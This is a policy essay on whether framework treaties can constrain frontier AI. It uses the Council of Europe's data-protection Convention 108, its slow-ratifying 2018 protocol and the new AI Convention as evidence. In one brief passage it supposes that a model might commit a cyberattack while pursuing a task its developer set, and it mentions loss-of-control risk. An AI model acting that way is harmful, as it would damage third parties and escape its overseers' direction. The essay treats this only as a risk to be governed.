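# Can framework treaties constrain advanced AI development? The record of data-protection Convention 108 and the Council of Europe's AI convention

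## What a framework treaty is and what constraining AI development would mean

A framework treaty is a binding agreement between states that sets general objectives and duties and leaves the detail to national law or later treaties. States have used the form mainly for environmental problems, such as air pollution, ozone depletion and climate change, but also for digital technology. In 1981 the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation in Strasbourg, opened for signature Convention 108, a treaty on the automatic processing of personal data. In September 2024 it opened a framework convention on artificial intelligence (the AI Convention), which aims to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law and is the first binding international treaty on AI. Several groups of researchers now propose a further treaty, aimed at the most capable AI systems and the companies that build them.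 Whether any framework treaty can change what those companies do depends partly on features common to all treaties.

### How a treaty comes to bind a state

A treaty passes through several steps before it has any effect, and it can stall at any of them. In the Council of Europe, government delegations negotiate the text, and the Committee of Ministers, where every member government has a seat, adopts it. According to the Council of Europe's treaty glossary, adoption requires two thirds of the votes cast and a majority of all the representatives, and it makes the wording final. The treaty then opens for signature.

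A state that signs a treaty announces that it intends to join, but commits itself to little. Under the United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), which governs other treaties, a signatory must refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, but only until it makes clear that it will not join. A state consents to the treaty's obligations by ratifying it, and many governments need their parliament's approval to do so. A state that never signed can usually join later by accession, which has the same legal effect as ratification. Signatories face no deadline for ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *The Treaty Office in a Nutshell* (2009).

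Even ratification creates no obligations until the treaty enters into force, which normally requires a minimum number of ratifications. The AI Convention needs five, including at least three from Council of Europe members. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatures, including that of the United States, and one ratification, by the European Union. The convention was therefore not in force two years after it opened for signature.

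Once a treaty is in force for a state, that state is a party to it and must carry it out in good faith. It may not use its own national law as an excuse for failing to do so. A state that stays out has no obligations under the treaty. Companies are not parties, so a treaty of this type reaches an AI developer only through a government that has joined and then legislates, supervises or enforces at home. Much of the treaty's practical effect depends on this national implementation.

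The Council of Europe, founded in 1949, has 46 member states and is separate from the European Union. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. Almost all its treaties are open to states outside Europe. By 2009, 26 non-members, including the United States, South Africa and Senegal, had signed or ratified at least one. Eleven non-members that helped negotiate the AI Convention may sign it directly. Any other non-member must wait until the treaty is in force and then be invited with the agreement of every existing party. Villalobos and Maas (2024), in *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, consider this a handicap because states that had little part in writing a treaty often decline to join it. They give the example of India, which had still not signed the Council's 2001 cybercrime convention when they wrote, partly for that reason.

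### Two kinds of framework treaty

International law does not define a framework treaty. *Framework Conventions as a Regulatory Tool* (Matz-Lück, 2009) describes such treaties as sharing a statement of objectives, a set of broad commitments and a general system of governance. They differ in where the detail comes from.

Convention 108 and the AI Convention state principles and rely on national law to carry them out. Each party chooses its own means, and the latitude can be wide. Many articles of the AI Convention require parties to "adopt or maintain" measures, and the Council of Europe (2024) makes clear in its explanatory report that a government may rely on laws it already had. Guidance without legal force, administrative practice and court decisions can also count as measures. This allows states with very different legal systems to accept one text, but it also means that a party can comply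 without changing anything.

Legal scholars usually use "framework convention" to mean a treaty that sets general duties and leaves the detail to protocols, which are further treaties attached to the first. Villalobos and Maas build their definition around this design. The ozone treaties follow it, with a 1985 convention that laid down general duties and a protocol two years later that limited particular chemicals. To keep work on protocols moving, the parent treaty normally creates a secretariat and a conference of the parties, a standing meeting of all the states that have joined. Villalobos and Maas cite the lawyer Timothy Meyer's argument for the design, which is that it stops states from picking new negotiating partners for each issue and so assures every party a place in later talks.

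Matz-Lück is more sceptical. A protocol is itself a treaty, subject to the same law and practice, so she sees no reason why it should be easier to negotiate or more flexible than any other agreement. Parties to the World Health Organization's tobacco convention, for example, adopted a protocol on illicit trade in 2012, but it took effect only in 2018, according to *The WHO FCTC's lessons for addressing the commercial determinants of health*.

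Some treaties combine the two steps. The Basel Convention on hazardous waste contained detailed rules on shipments from the start and left liability for a later protocol. Villalobos and Maas recommend a similar hybrid for AI, with specific obligations where states already agree. The AI Convention has a conference of the parties and could also acquire protocols, but parties can carry out its obligations without them.

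### What there is to constrain

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the work of building them. A handful of companies do this work, most of them in the United States and China. Four of their activities matter for a treaty. Training is a very large computation on specialised chips, through which a model acquires its abilities from data. Testing checks the model for dangerous abilities. Internal use is the company's use of the model for its own software and research, possibly long before outsiders see it. Release can mean selling access to the model as a service, or publishing its weights, the numbers that make it up, which anyone can then copy. A rule that applied only on release would not cover a model that its developer kept in-house.

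*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025), a review of treaty proposals, reports that most would regulate any model whose training took more than a set number of arithmetic operations. The EU's AI Act already uses such a threshold, 10<sup>25</sup> operations, to identify models that may pose what it calls systemic risk. The measure is crude, but it works as a first filter because more computation tends to make models more capable, and more capable models can be more dangerous. Above the threshold, the proposals typically require evaluations of the model, protection against theft and checks on the company's own safety procedures. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI already test for some dangerous abilities under policies they wrote themselves, so one effect of a treaty might be to make such testing mandatory for them. However, Britain's AI Security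 Institute said in 2024 that evaluations could not yet certify a system as safe.

The most familiar risk is misuse, in which a person uses a model to mount cyberattacks, produce fake content, or make a biological or chemical weapon. Another is loss of control, in which people can no longer direct or stop a system. Experts disagree about how likely or how near this is, though some think it could end in human extinction. Cyberattacks can fall under either risk, because a person can order a break-in and a model can also commit one while pursuing a task its developer set for other purposes. Scholefield and colleagues leave aside effects on employment, inequality and the environment, which the proposals they review do not directly address. Cass-Beggs and colleagues (2024) argue in *Framework Convention on Global AI Challenges* that existing international efforts do not appear on track to detect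 or prevent the development of unacceptably dangerous systems.

### When a constraint is meaningful

A treaty meaningfully constrains AI development if some developer or government acts differently because of it. For example, a company might delay a release to run a test it would have skipped if a law implementing the treaty had not required it, or a government might keep a safety law it would otherwise have repealed. A new statute that only requires what every developer was already doing does not count.

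According to *The politics of multilateral environmental agreements*, some scholars of environmental treaties ask whether a treaty solved the problem that prompted it, while others look separately at its outputs, outcomes and impacts (roughly, the rules it produced, the conduct that changed and the state of the world afterwards). The definition above is based on changes in conduct. Counting new rules would be too generous, and requiring a treaty to solve the problem would be too strict, since a treaty could slow several dangerous projects and still leave danger behind.

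A treaty's effect is hard to establish because nobody can observe what would have happened without it. In *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, Hoxtell (2025) found from interviews that EU officials knew during the negotiations that compliance with the EU's own AI Act would satisfy the AI Convention. When the EU ratified the treaty, it declared that it would apply it to private companies through the Act. If a European developer now behaves more cautiously, the Act is the more obvious cause. Crediting the treaty takes further evidence, such as a repeal that the treaty prevented or a state elsewhere that legislated in order to join.

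### Five questions to put to any treaty

Five questions help establish whether a treaty could have had such an effect. They overlap with features that researchers on environmental treaties commonly treat as essential, including membership, enforcement and the capacity to adapt. Failure on any one of them can leave a treaty without effect.

1. Have the states that matter joined? A treaty creates no duties for a state that stays out. *The latent net effectiveness of institutional complexes*, a study of environmental treaties, measures membership by the share of world economic output that the ratifying states account for. The absence of the United States brings the Convention on Biological Diversity down to 0.714 on a scale that ends at 1. For frontier AI the more telling weight would be each state's share of frontier development, and on that scale a treaty without the United States and China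 would score close to zero however many others joined.

2. Does the text cover the activity? If it does not, a party can honour the treaty in full while the activity goes on as before. An exclusion puts an activity outside a treaty altogether. An exception is narrower, and lets a state depart from a rule only on stated conditions.

3. Does national law change? Developers answer to national law, so a treaty that makes no difference to any statute, or to what any regulator may do, gives them no legal reason to behave differently.

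4. Do breaches have consequences? Where they have none, a state or company that gains from breaking a rule can do so at no cost. Research by Hoffman and colleagues, which *Ethical and Practical Considerations for an Agreement to Ensure Equitable Vaccine Access* summarises, found that treaties outside trade and finance have often fallen short of their aims, and that enforcement mechanisms are the main thing negotiators can adjust to improve matters.

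5. Can the rules be updated in time? A rule that fitted one generation of models may miss the next. Some researchers want regulators to revise computing thresholds as often as every couple of months. An amendment to the AI Convention, by contrast, takes effect only once every party has accepted it, and the protocol of 2018 that updates Convention 108 was still collecting ratifications in May 2026, when Moldova's arrived.

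### Reasoning from personal data to AI

The main reason to study data protection is that Convention 108 is 45 years old, while no treaty on AI has been in force long enough to have a record. Convention 108 and the AI convention also come from the same organisation, use the same technique, and concern digital technologies that change faster than legislation. Hoxtell describes the resulting problem as the Collingridge dilemma: early on, regulators do not know what harm a technology will do, and by the time they know, industry and users have formed habits that are hard to change. In both fields, private companies hold much of the relevant power, and government agencies with an interest in the technology work in secret. If states have resisted outside scrutiny of how their intelligence services use personal data, they will probably resist scrutiny of how those services use frontier models.

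Villalobos and Maas warn that many proposals for AI institutions rest on light analogies, and the comparison with data protection has several weak points. Almost every employer, hospital, shop and public office handles personal data, while frontier models come from a few sites that depend on large numbers of specialised chips with a concentrated supply chain. This should make frontier developers easier to find and count than the holders of personal data, but it also means that one state's absence could matter far more. If one country stays out of Convention 108, people elsewhere keep most of their protection, whereas one country that permits a dangerous training run may endanger people everywhere.

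*Strategies for achieving global collective action on antimicrobial resistance* contrasts how human rights and disarmament treaties are enforced. States gain little directly from one another's compliance with human rights treaties, which rely on reporting, monitoring and individual complaints. Under disarmament treaties, every state has an interest in how the others behave, and enforcement relies on independent inspection. Convention 108 and the AI Convention come from the human rights tradition, but the graver risks of frontier AI look more like a disarmament problem. Success or failure with complaints about personal data is therefore weak evidence of whether inspections of AI developers would work.

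The two fields also differ in timing. A data-protection authority can often act after the event, by ordering a company to correct or delete a record, and the person affected can complain. Some harms from leaked data are permanent, but they fall on identifiable people, and regulators can learn from one case before the next. A government cannot recall model weights once others have copied them, and if the more pessimistic experts are right about loss of control, there may be no later case to learn from. Rules to prevent loss of control would have to apply during training or testing, before anyone had a harm to complain about.

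## How Convention 108 spread, and why its update is not in force

The Council of Europe opened Convention 108 for signature on 28 January 1981, and the treaty took effect on 1 October 1985. It now has 55 parties in Europe, Africa and Latin America. In October 2018 the Council opened a protocol to modernise the treaty, but the protocol still needs four more ratifications to take effect. The treaty's spread is relevant to the first of the five questions, whether the states that matter have joined, and the protocol's delay to the fifth, whether states can update the rules in time.

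### What the 1981 text requires

Convention 108 is the Council of Europe's *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing of Personal Data*. Only eight of its 27 articles set out principles for handling data. In the preamble, the member states say they want to extend the protection of privacy as more personal data crosses borders, while keeping information moving freely between peoples. The treaty applies to public bodies and private companies, and it defines personal data as any information about an identifiable individual.

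Article 4 sets out the central duty. Each party must take "the necessary measures in its domestic law" to give effect to the principles by the day the treaty takes effect for that party. A state whose law falls short therefore has to legislate before it joins.

The principles are general. Organisations must obtain personal data fairly and lawfully, store it for specified purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. The data must be accurate, relevant and not excessive, and organisations may not keep it in identifiable form longer than the purpose requires. They must protect stored data against loss and unauthorised access. They may use computers to process data on racial origin, political opinions, religious beliefs, health, sexual life or criminal convictions only where national law provides appropriate safeguards. Individuals can find out whether an organisation holds data about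 them, obtain it in an intelligible form, have it corrected or erased if the processing broke the law, and seek a remedy if the organisation ignores a request to see or correct it.

Convention 108 leaves much to each party. A party must establish "appropriate" sanctions but chooses what they are, and it may give people more protection than the treaty requires. The 1981 text does not require an independent regulator; a separate protocol added that requirement in 2001. A state may not attach reservations (statements that exempt it from part of a treaty), but it may declare that it will not apply the convention to certain categories of data files, as long as its own law does not already protect them. It then cannot insist that other parties apply the convention to those categories.

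The convention also gave governments that wanted their companies to receive data from abroad a commercial reason to join, which few human rights treaties offer. Under Article 12, a party may not block transfers of personal data to another party, or require special authorisation for them, solely to protect privacy. It may make exceptions where its law has special provisions for a category of data and the other party offers no equivalent protection, or where the data would only pass through the other party on its way to a country outside the treaty.

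### From five parties to 55

The convention would take effect at the start of the month after three months had passed since the fifth ratification by a Council of Europe member. It took effect on 1 October 1985, so the fifth ratification must have come in June 1985, almost four and a half years after the convention opened for signature.

Growth in Europe was slow after that. Portugal became a party in 1994 and Moldova in 2008. Türkiye, the last Council member to join the convention, signed in 1981 but ratified only in 2016, when it passed its first general data protection law. Its signature had committed it to little for 35 years, but ratifying without such a law would have put it in breach of Article 4 from the first day. All 46 members are now parties, and Russia remains bound by the convention despite leaving the Council in 2022.

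States outside the Council of Europe need an invitation to join Convention 108. The Treaty Office's guidance note, *Convention for the Protection of Individuals with regard to Automatic Processing* (2022), describes the procedure. By custom, the state first writes to the Secretary General. The Secretariat then consults all the member states and the other parties, and a committee of experts gives its opinion on the request. Finally, every Council member that has ratified the convention must agree. Since 2013 an invitation has been valid for only five years, so a government that is slow to change its law may have to start again.

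Uruguay was the first country to complete this process, in 2013. The expert committee had considered its request in 2011, according to a list of opinions on the Council of Europe's *Parties* page. Mauritius and Senegal followed. Tunisia became a party in November 2017, and Cabo Verde and Mexico joined on 1 October 2018, bringing the total to 53, according to DataGuidance's *Cape Verde and Mexico become parties to Convention 108* (2018). Argentina and Morocco brought it to 55 in 2019. Mexico joined about a year after the committee's opinion, while Morocco took seven years. Burkina Faso, whose request the committee assessed in 2016, has not joined.

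No state has joined Convention 108 since Morocco. Newcomers must now accept the 2018 protocol along with the original treaty, which makes joining harder, and none has yet done so. Some states are still interested. Brazil began a preliminary check of its law against the updated text in early 2026, and Kazakhstan became an observer on the treaty's committee at its June meeting, according to the Council of Europe's *Abridged Report* (2026) of that meeting.

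The United States and China are not parties, and neither has signed. In March 2021, *Dawn of a new era of global data protection?* (Natarajan, Rinke and Weise, 2021) named eight countries as promising candidates, mostly because their laws already resembled European ones: Canada, Japan, New Zealand, Brazil, Australia, South Korea, Chile and India. None of them has joined. The paper also described the United States as a possible supporter, though it called the new Biden administration's approach uncertain.

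Convention 108 has a mixed record as a data protection treaty and is a poor model for frontier AI. The United States and China are not parties, but the treaty can reach their companies indirectly, because they must obey the data protection laws of the countries where they do business. This works less well for AI. A government can regulate a foreign chatbot that its residents use, but a training run in Texas or a company's internal use of an unreleased model in California need not involve any party's territory. Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, and France are both parties. However, DeepMind's owner is American, and a frontier AI treaty with the same membership would miss most frontier development.

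### What the update adds

The Council of Europe's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals* (2018) rewrites most of the 1981 text, and the result is known as Convention 108+. The earliest step cited in the protocol's preamble is a resolution that European justice ministers passed in November 2010, almost eight years before states could sign the protocol.

The changes that matter most for AI concern automated decisions. People would gain a right to have their views considered in any decision that significantly affects them and is based solely on automated processing, unless a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards. They could also ask for the reasoning behind data processing whose results an organisation applies to them. For example, a bank that let a model reject loan applications would normally have to consider an applicant's views and, if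 asked, explain how it had reached the result. The 1981 convention contains neither right.

Organisations would take on new duties as well:

- They would have to examine the likely impact of processing on people's rights before they start, and design it to keep the risk low.
- They would have to tell people who is processing their data, on what legal basis, for what purposes and who will receive it.
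- They would have to report serious data breaches to the national supervisory authority without delay.
- They would have to be able to demonstrate that they comply.

The protocol also adds genetic data, biometric data and trade union membership to the sensitive categories, and no longer lets states exclude whole categories of files by declaration. It moves the 2001 protocol's provisions on supervisory authorities into the main text, introduces a procedure for reviewing each party's compliance, and allows the European Union to join the convention.

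A company that trains a model on text containing personal data could fall under several of these duties, including the prior assessment. But that assessment concerns the rights of the people whose data the company uses. It would not require the company to find out whether the model could help somebody attack a power grid, or whether its developers could still control it. Convention 108+ would therefore regulate much of what AI does to individuals but little of what makes the most capable systems dangerous, which limits what it could contribute on the second question, coverage.

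### Thirty-eight ratifications

Under the 1981 text, an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. This rule had already stalled amendments that the Council's Committee of Ministers approved in June 1999, which were still not in force when the protocol opened for signature 19 years later. The protocol provides that those amendments lose their purpose once it takes effect.

The protocol kept the unanimity requirement for its first five years. Since October 2023 it has needed only 38 parties to enter into force, and it will bind only the states that have ratified it. The others will remain under the 1981 text. If unanimity were still required, any single party could block the update indefinitely, including Russia, which signed in 2018 and has not ratified.

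When the five years ended, 28 states had ratified, ten too few. Portugal became the 29th a week later. Moldova became the 34th on 15 May 2026, and no other state had ratified by early November. The table shows the number of ratifications in each year, counted from the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection of Individuals*.

| Year | New ratifications | Total |
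|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 0 | 0 |
| 2019 | 2 | 2 |
| 2020 | 8 | 10 |
| 2021 | 5 | 15 |
| 2022 | 5 | 20 |
| 2023 | 11 | 31 |
| 2024 | 0 | 31 |
| 2025 | 2 | 33 |
| 2026 (to early November) | 1 | 34 |

Twelve states have signed the protocol but not ratified it. Seven are in the European Union: Belgium, the Czech Republic, Ireland, Latvia, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Sweden. Any four of these seven could bring the protocol into force by ratifying it. The other five signatories are Britain, Norway, Russia, Cabo Verde and Tunisia. Nine parties to the original convention, including Denmark, Türkiye, Ukraine and Mexico, have not signed the protocol.

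The 1981 convention entered into force four years and eight months after it opened for signature. By early December 2026, the protocol had been open for eight years and almost two months and still was not in force.

| | Convention 108 | Amending protocol |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 28 January 1981 | 10 October 2018 |
| Ratifications needed | 5 | All parties; 38 since October 2023 |
| Fifth ratification | June 1985 | 10 June 2020 |
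| Entry into force | 1 October 1985 | Not yet |
| Time from opening | 4 years 8 months | 8 years 2 months and counting |

The protocol collected five ratifications in 20 months, while the original convention took some 53 months. Under the 1981 rule, which required only five, the protocol would have taken effect on 1 October 2020, less than two years after it opened for signature. Its delay therefore comes mostly from its higher threshold. With a low threshold, though, five states would have moved to the new rules while some 50 stayed with the old ones, and authorities would have had to work with two versions of the treaty for years. The drafters of an AI treaty would face the same choice, and a high threshold would give them a text that covers many states but takes effect late.

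### Why ratification has been slow

The 34 ratifications so far fall short of the threshold, and 21 parties have yet to ratify. One reason is that the protocol requires a state to have the necessary national law in force when it ratifies. Monaco signed on the first day, in October 2018, but its parliament did not pass the legislation it needed until six years later. It then passed two laws on the same day, one to authorise ratification and the other to overhaul the country's data protection rules, as News.mc reported. Monaco ratified three months later, in March 2025.

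A common explanation for EU states' hesitation is that they already have the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's own data protection law, which has applied directly in every member state since May 2018. The GDPR covers most of the same ground as the protocol, and Natarajan and colleagues describe the two texts as "cut from the same cloth". Residents of an EU state lose little if their government does not ratify the protocol, so ratification can easily wait behind more pressing bills.

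It is plausible that the GDPR makes ratification less urgent for EU states, but the figures only partly support this explanation. Of the 27 EU states, 19 have ratified (70%), compared with 15 of the 28 other parties (54%). The GDPR also makes ratification easier, because an EU state needs to change little in its law. It probably does explain why the last few EU states, whose ratifications are now decisive, are in no hurry. The European Commission seems to see this as a problem too. In March 2026 its representatives told the committee's steering group that it would support member states in ratifying, according to the Council of Europe's *65th meeting of the Bureau of the Committee of Convention 108* (2026).

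For countries outside the EU, the difficulty is more that the benefit of ratifying is uncertain. The protocol keeps the 1981 promise of free data flows but adds an exception for parties bound by the shared rules of a regional organisation, which in practice means the EU. A country that ratifies Convention 108+ therefore still has no guarantee of receiving personal data from EU companies. For that it generally needs an adequacy decision, in which the European Commission finds that the country protects personal data well enough for data to flow there freely. Under the GDPR, the Commission should take membership of Convention 108 into account, but membership is not decisive.

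A country can also get an EU adequacy decision without joining Convention 108. In January 2024 the European Commission confirmed 11 existing adequacy decisions, including those for Canada, Israel and New Zealand, which are not parties. Brazil and the EU announced a mutual adequacy decision in January 2026, when Brazil had joined neither the convention nor its update. A government interested mainly in trade with Europe therefore doesn't need the treaty, although changing its law to get an adequacy decision may make it easier to join later.

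Natarajan and colleagues point to further obstacles for poorer countries. Governments there may worry that strict rules could hurt their start-ups, and many lack the money and staff to run an effective regulator. Relying heavily on consent also assumes that people understand what they are agreeing to, which is less likely where few have used digital services for long. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the EU should cover some of the costs by funding technical help and training, and should offer better access to its market to countries that join.

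The protocol's difficulties are part of a wider pattern. The Australian privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf reviews international privacy agreements every two years, including adequacy decisions, trade agreements and Convention 108+. He concluded that the development of international standards had largely stalled in 2021 and 2022, and in *Global data privacy 2025* he found "only halting progress" in 2023 and 2024. The protocol received 11 ratifications in 2023 and none in 2024.

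Three states have ratified the protocol since the start of 2024. If others continue at that rate, it will reach 38 ratifications in late 2030, 12 years after it opened for signature. This projection is crude, and a few EU parliaments could prove it wrong within months by ratifying. OpenAI published its first GPT model four months before the protocol opened, so for nearly the whole history of large language models, the rules that states had agreed on have not been in force.

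Once in force, Convention 108+ would be somewhat easier to amend. The Committee of Ministers could decide unanimously that an amendment will take effect three years after it opens for acceptance, without each party having to ratify it. If any party objected, the amendment would not take effect until that party accepted it. Even without objections, three years would be too slow for a rule such as a computing threshold.

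In the meantime, parties to the protocol may declare that they will apply it provisionally, but only towards others that have made the same declaration. The treaty's committee also issues non-binding guidance, which does not need ratification. In June 2026, three and a half years after the release of ChatGPT, the committee discussed draft guidelines on privacy in systems based on large language models and gave governments two weeks to comment.

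## What Convention 108 changed in national law

Britain had no general data protection law when Convention 108 opened for signature in January 1981. Parliament passed one in 1984 so that the government could ratify the treaty. The European Union had no data protection law until 1995, so the British case shows what Convention 108 could achieve without EU pressure. In most later cases the EU was also pushing governments to adopt such laws, which makes the treaty's effect much harder to isolate.

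### Britain's slow start

In 1972 a British government committee under Sir Kenneth Younger set out principles for handling personal information on computers, but no law followed. In 1975 a Labour government accepted in a White Paper, a formal statement of policy, that computer users could "no longer remain the sole judges" of whether their systems protected privacy. It then asked a second committee, under Sir Norman Lindop, to advise on legislation.

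Lindop's committee met 50 times and published its report in December 1978. Lord Elwyn-Jones, who spoke for Labour in the House of Lords, summarised its proposals there (Hansard, 1983). The committee wanted an independent authority that could inspect computer systems, carry out spot checks and draft detailed, legally binding codes of practice for different kinds of computer user. McBride (1984), in *Citizen's Privacy and Data Banks*, explains that the committee did not want to leave enforcement to individuals, who would lack the expertise and money for it.

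The Conservatives came to power in 1979 and consulted on the report again. According to McBride, the new government had no sympathy with independent agencies, and "procrastination became the order of the day". The government also objected to the cost. In a written answer in Hansard (1980), the Home Secretary, William Whitelaw, said Lindop's proposals could cost several million pounds.

### Why the government changed its mind

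By then seven European countries had laws that allowed them to stop personal data from leaving for Britain: Austria, Denmark, France, West Germany, Luxembourg, Norway and Sweden. Whitelaw knew of only two refusals, both by Sweden in 1974. In June 1980 another Home Office minister, Lord Belstead, had told the Lords that the government had no evidence that laws in the European Community had cut Britain off (Hansard, 1980). British firms were still worried, because computer bureaux processed data for customers abroad and multinationals moved staff and customer records between countries.

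Convention 108 made the threat of blocked data transfers to Britain more serious by confirming that a country with a data protection law could refuse to send personal data to a country without one. But Article 12 generally barred such refusals between parties, so Britain could remove the risk from every other party at once by passing a data protection law and ratifying the convention. The 1981 text did not require any country to refuse a transfer. A rule against sending data to countries with inadequate protection came only with the additional protocol of 2001.

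Britain voted for the text of the convention but did not sign it in January 1981. A minister explained that the government first had to decide whether it wanted data protection law at all (Hansard, 1981). On 19 March, Whitelaw announced in a written answer that the government would legislate when it had the opportunity, and that the new law would enable Britain to ratify the convention (Hansard, 1981). Britain signed in May.

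Businesses kept pressing for the law. In January 1982 the Labour MP Michael Meacher quoted a director of Lucas Industries, a large engineering company, who had warned that the balance of payments would "suffer dramatically" if Britain did not adopt Lindop's proposals (Hansard, 1982). McBride describes an "unholy alliance" between the computer industry and the National Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group that wanted the law for different reasons.

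Ministers were open about the commercial motive. Whitelaw told the Commons in April 1983 that the government "must not allow any excuse for sanctions against the United Kingdom" (Hansard, 1983). An election that summer killed the first bill, and the government introduced a second. Whitelaw's successor, Leon Brittan, told MPs early in 1984 that ratification "must be the central target of the legislation" and would admit Britain to a "European data protection club" (Hansard, *Data Protection Bill*).

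Opposition politicians also attributed the bill to the convention. Elwyn-Jones said that the convention had put a pistol to the government's head. Gerald Kaufman, Labour's spokesman in the Commons, argued that the government would never have introduced a bill if it had not needed to conform to the treaty. Both had an interest in belittling the government's concern for privacy, but ministers gave the same explanation.

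Britain was under pressure to legislate from more than the treaty. The seven national laws were already a threat before it opened, and in autumn 1980 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, adopted non-binding privacy guidelines that Britain also wanted to endorse. Whitelaw had promised a statement on Lindop's report in October 1980, three months before states could sign the convention. According to the catalogue entry for a Downing Street letter in the Margaret Thatcher Foundation's *Science & Technology* file, the prime minister stressed the need for data protection legislation. *Data protection legislation in the United Kingdom* (Warren and Dearnley, 2005) attributes the Act to overseas legislation and to Britain's wish to keep its place in the international flow of information, and adds that Britain passed it, "albeit grudgingly".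 Britain would probably have legislated eventually without the treaty, but the treaty gave the government a deadline of sorts and a standard to meet.

### What the Act contained

Before the Data Protection Act 1984, an organisation in Britain could generally disclose what it held about a person to anyone, unless it owed that person a duty of confidence. With few exceptions, people had no legal right to see their files. The Act required organisations that processed personal data by computer to join a public register, and made it an offence to hold such data without registering. People gained the right to see data about themselves and could claim compensation if inaccurate, lost or wrongly disclosed data harmed them. A new official, the Data Protection Registrar, could order an organisation to comply with eight data protection principles, remove it from the register or stop it from sending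 data abroad. McBride cites a Home Office estimate that the Act would reach 80,000 systems, and others of up to half a million.

The principles followed the convention closely but predated it. Lord Elton, who took the second bill through the Lords, said in Hansard (1983) that the Younger committee had put them forward in 1972 and that they formed the basis of the convention. The treaty gave Britain a commercial reason to enact principles that its own advisers had proposed 12 years earlier.

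The convention also shaped some of the details. The Confederation of British Industry, the main employers' organisation, complained that too many businesses would have to register. Brittan replied that a public register was an obvious way to let people find out who held files on them, as Article 8 required. As concessions to business, the government did exempt data that firms used only for payroll and accounts, and information the law already required them to publish.

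Where the convention left a choice, the government usually chose the narrower rule.

| | Convention 108 (1981) | Lindop committee (1978) | 1984 Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records covered | Computerised; states may add paper files | Computerised | Computerised |
| Regulator | Independent regulator not required | Independent authority with several members | A single registrar |
| Detailed rules for each sector | Not required | About 50 binding codes of practice | No binding codes |

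The bill covered only computerised records, which mattered a great deal at the time. Roy Hattersley, who led for Labour in the April 1983 debate, said that doctors kept only 5 per cent of medical records on computers, so the bill would not have covered the other 95 per cent. He also feared that firms might move sensitive information to paper to escape the law. Brittan answered that people were worried about computers' ability to search and link records, and that a scheme that also covered paper files would be unworkable.

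McBride's conclusion that the Act did at most the minimum that ratification required is a little harsh. Whitelaw pointed out that the exemptions for policing and tax were much narrower than Article 9 of the convention allowed. The convention did not require an independent data protection authority, and the government ruled one out in March 1981, but its bill created a registrar who could be removed only by a vote of both Houses of Parliament. Elwyn-Jones argued that an exemption for immigration control might breach the convention. The government dropped the exemption, but gave its effect on race relations as the reason.

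Britain did not ratify until 26 August 1987, according to the convention's official British printing, and the treaty bound it from December of that year. The Act had to come into effect in stages, and the registrar could enforce the principles only after a two-year transition. The process took more than six years from signature, even though the government wanted to ratify and had a parliamentary majority.

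### The spread of privacy laws outside Europe

Greenleaf compared the privacy laws of countries outside Europe with European standards, according to an abstract reproduced on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2012). He first identified what was distinctively European by comparing Convention 108 and the EU's 1995 Data Protection Directive with the OECD guidelines and a similar framework for Asia-Pacific countries. At that time 89 countries had privacy laws covering most of their private sectors.

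Greenleaf (2018), in *Convention 108 and Convention 108+*, defined a data privacy law by the nine elements that the OECD guidelines and Convention 108 shared. The 1995 Directive added ten principles. Of the 128 countries with privacy laws in November 2018, 75 were outside Europe, and their laws contained on average at least seven of the ten. Laws in the largest economies outside Europe contained about six. Greenleaf concluded that the global standard was more than halfway from the 1980s texts to the Directive.

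There is a lot of variation around the average, and the average does not measure the influence of the 1981 treaty. The Directive had requirements that the original convention lacked, including an independent data protection authority, limits on data exports, limits on automated decisions and a right to object to processing. The Council of Europe added the first two to its own rules in 2001, in response to the Directive, and put the others into Convention 108+. If a country in Asia or Africa has all of them, its legislators probably had the Directive or another country's version of it in mind. The nine older elements are no better evidence of the treaty's influence, because legislators could have found them in the OECD guidelines.

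The number of countries with data privacy laws has continued to grow since Sweden passed the first in 1973, and Greenleaf (2025) counted 172 by March 2025 in *172 countries with data privacy laws*. On average, 3.3 countries a year have passed their first law since 1973, and the rate has risen to 5.4 since 2020. In *Global data privacy laws 2025* (Greenleaf, 2025), he judged that revisions of existing laws now matter more than first laws, of which there were 12 in 2023 and 2024. The IAPP, the privacy profession's trade body, gives a lower total in its survey *Data protection and privacy laws now in effect in 144 countries*. The two counts use different criteria, and Greenleaf's includes some territories that are not states (18 in 2018).

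Whichever count is right, most countries with privacy laws have not joined Convention 108, which has 55 parties. In his 2018 presentation, Greenleaf also identified 36 countries outside the treaty that could qualify if they met the standards of Convention 108+, though nine of them had not yet appointed a regulator. Only two of the 36, Argentina and Morocco, have since become parties. Evidently a country can adopt much of the European model without wanting to join the treaty.

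### How adequacy decisions work

Articles 25 and 26 of the 1995 Directive set a common EU rule on sending Europeans' personal data abroad. EU countries had to allow transfers to countries that protected the data adequately. They generally had to block transfers elsewhere unless the exporter could offer other safeguards or rely on an exception. The GDPR, which replaced the Directive in 2018, keeps this system.

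Under the GDPR, the European Commission decides whether a country protects data adequately by assessing its data protection law, the independence of its regulator, its security and police agencies' access to data, and its international commitments. The Commission must obtain an opinion from the board of European data protection authorities and the approval of a committee of member states. It must review each adequacy decision at least every four years and can withdraw it. Without such a decision, a company sending data to the country usually has to sign standard contract clauses with each recipient and check that the recipient can honour them, which costs money and can lead to a court case.

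Membership of Convention 108 counts in a country's favour in EU adequacy assessments because of recital 105 in the GDPR's preamble, which also refers to the 2001 protocol. A recital guides interpretation but does not create a right. Greenleaf (2016), in *Renewing data protection Convention 108*, reports that EU representatives at two conferences in Strasbourg called accession "a key element in our assessment of adequacy". They also said that every country aspiring to EU membership had been required to accede. For those countries, including Türkiye, joining the treaty was partly a step towards joining the EU.

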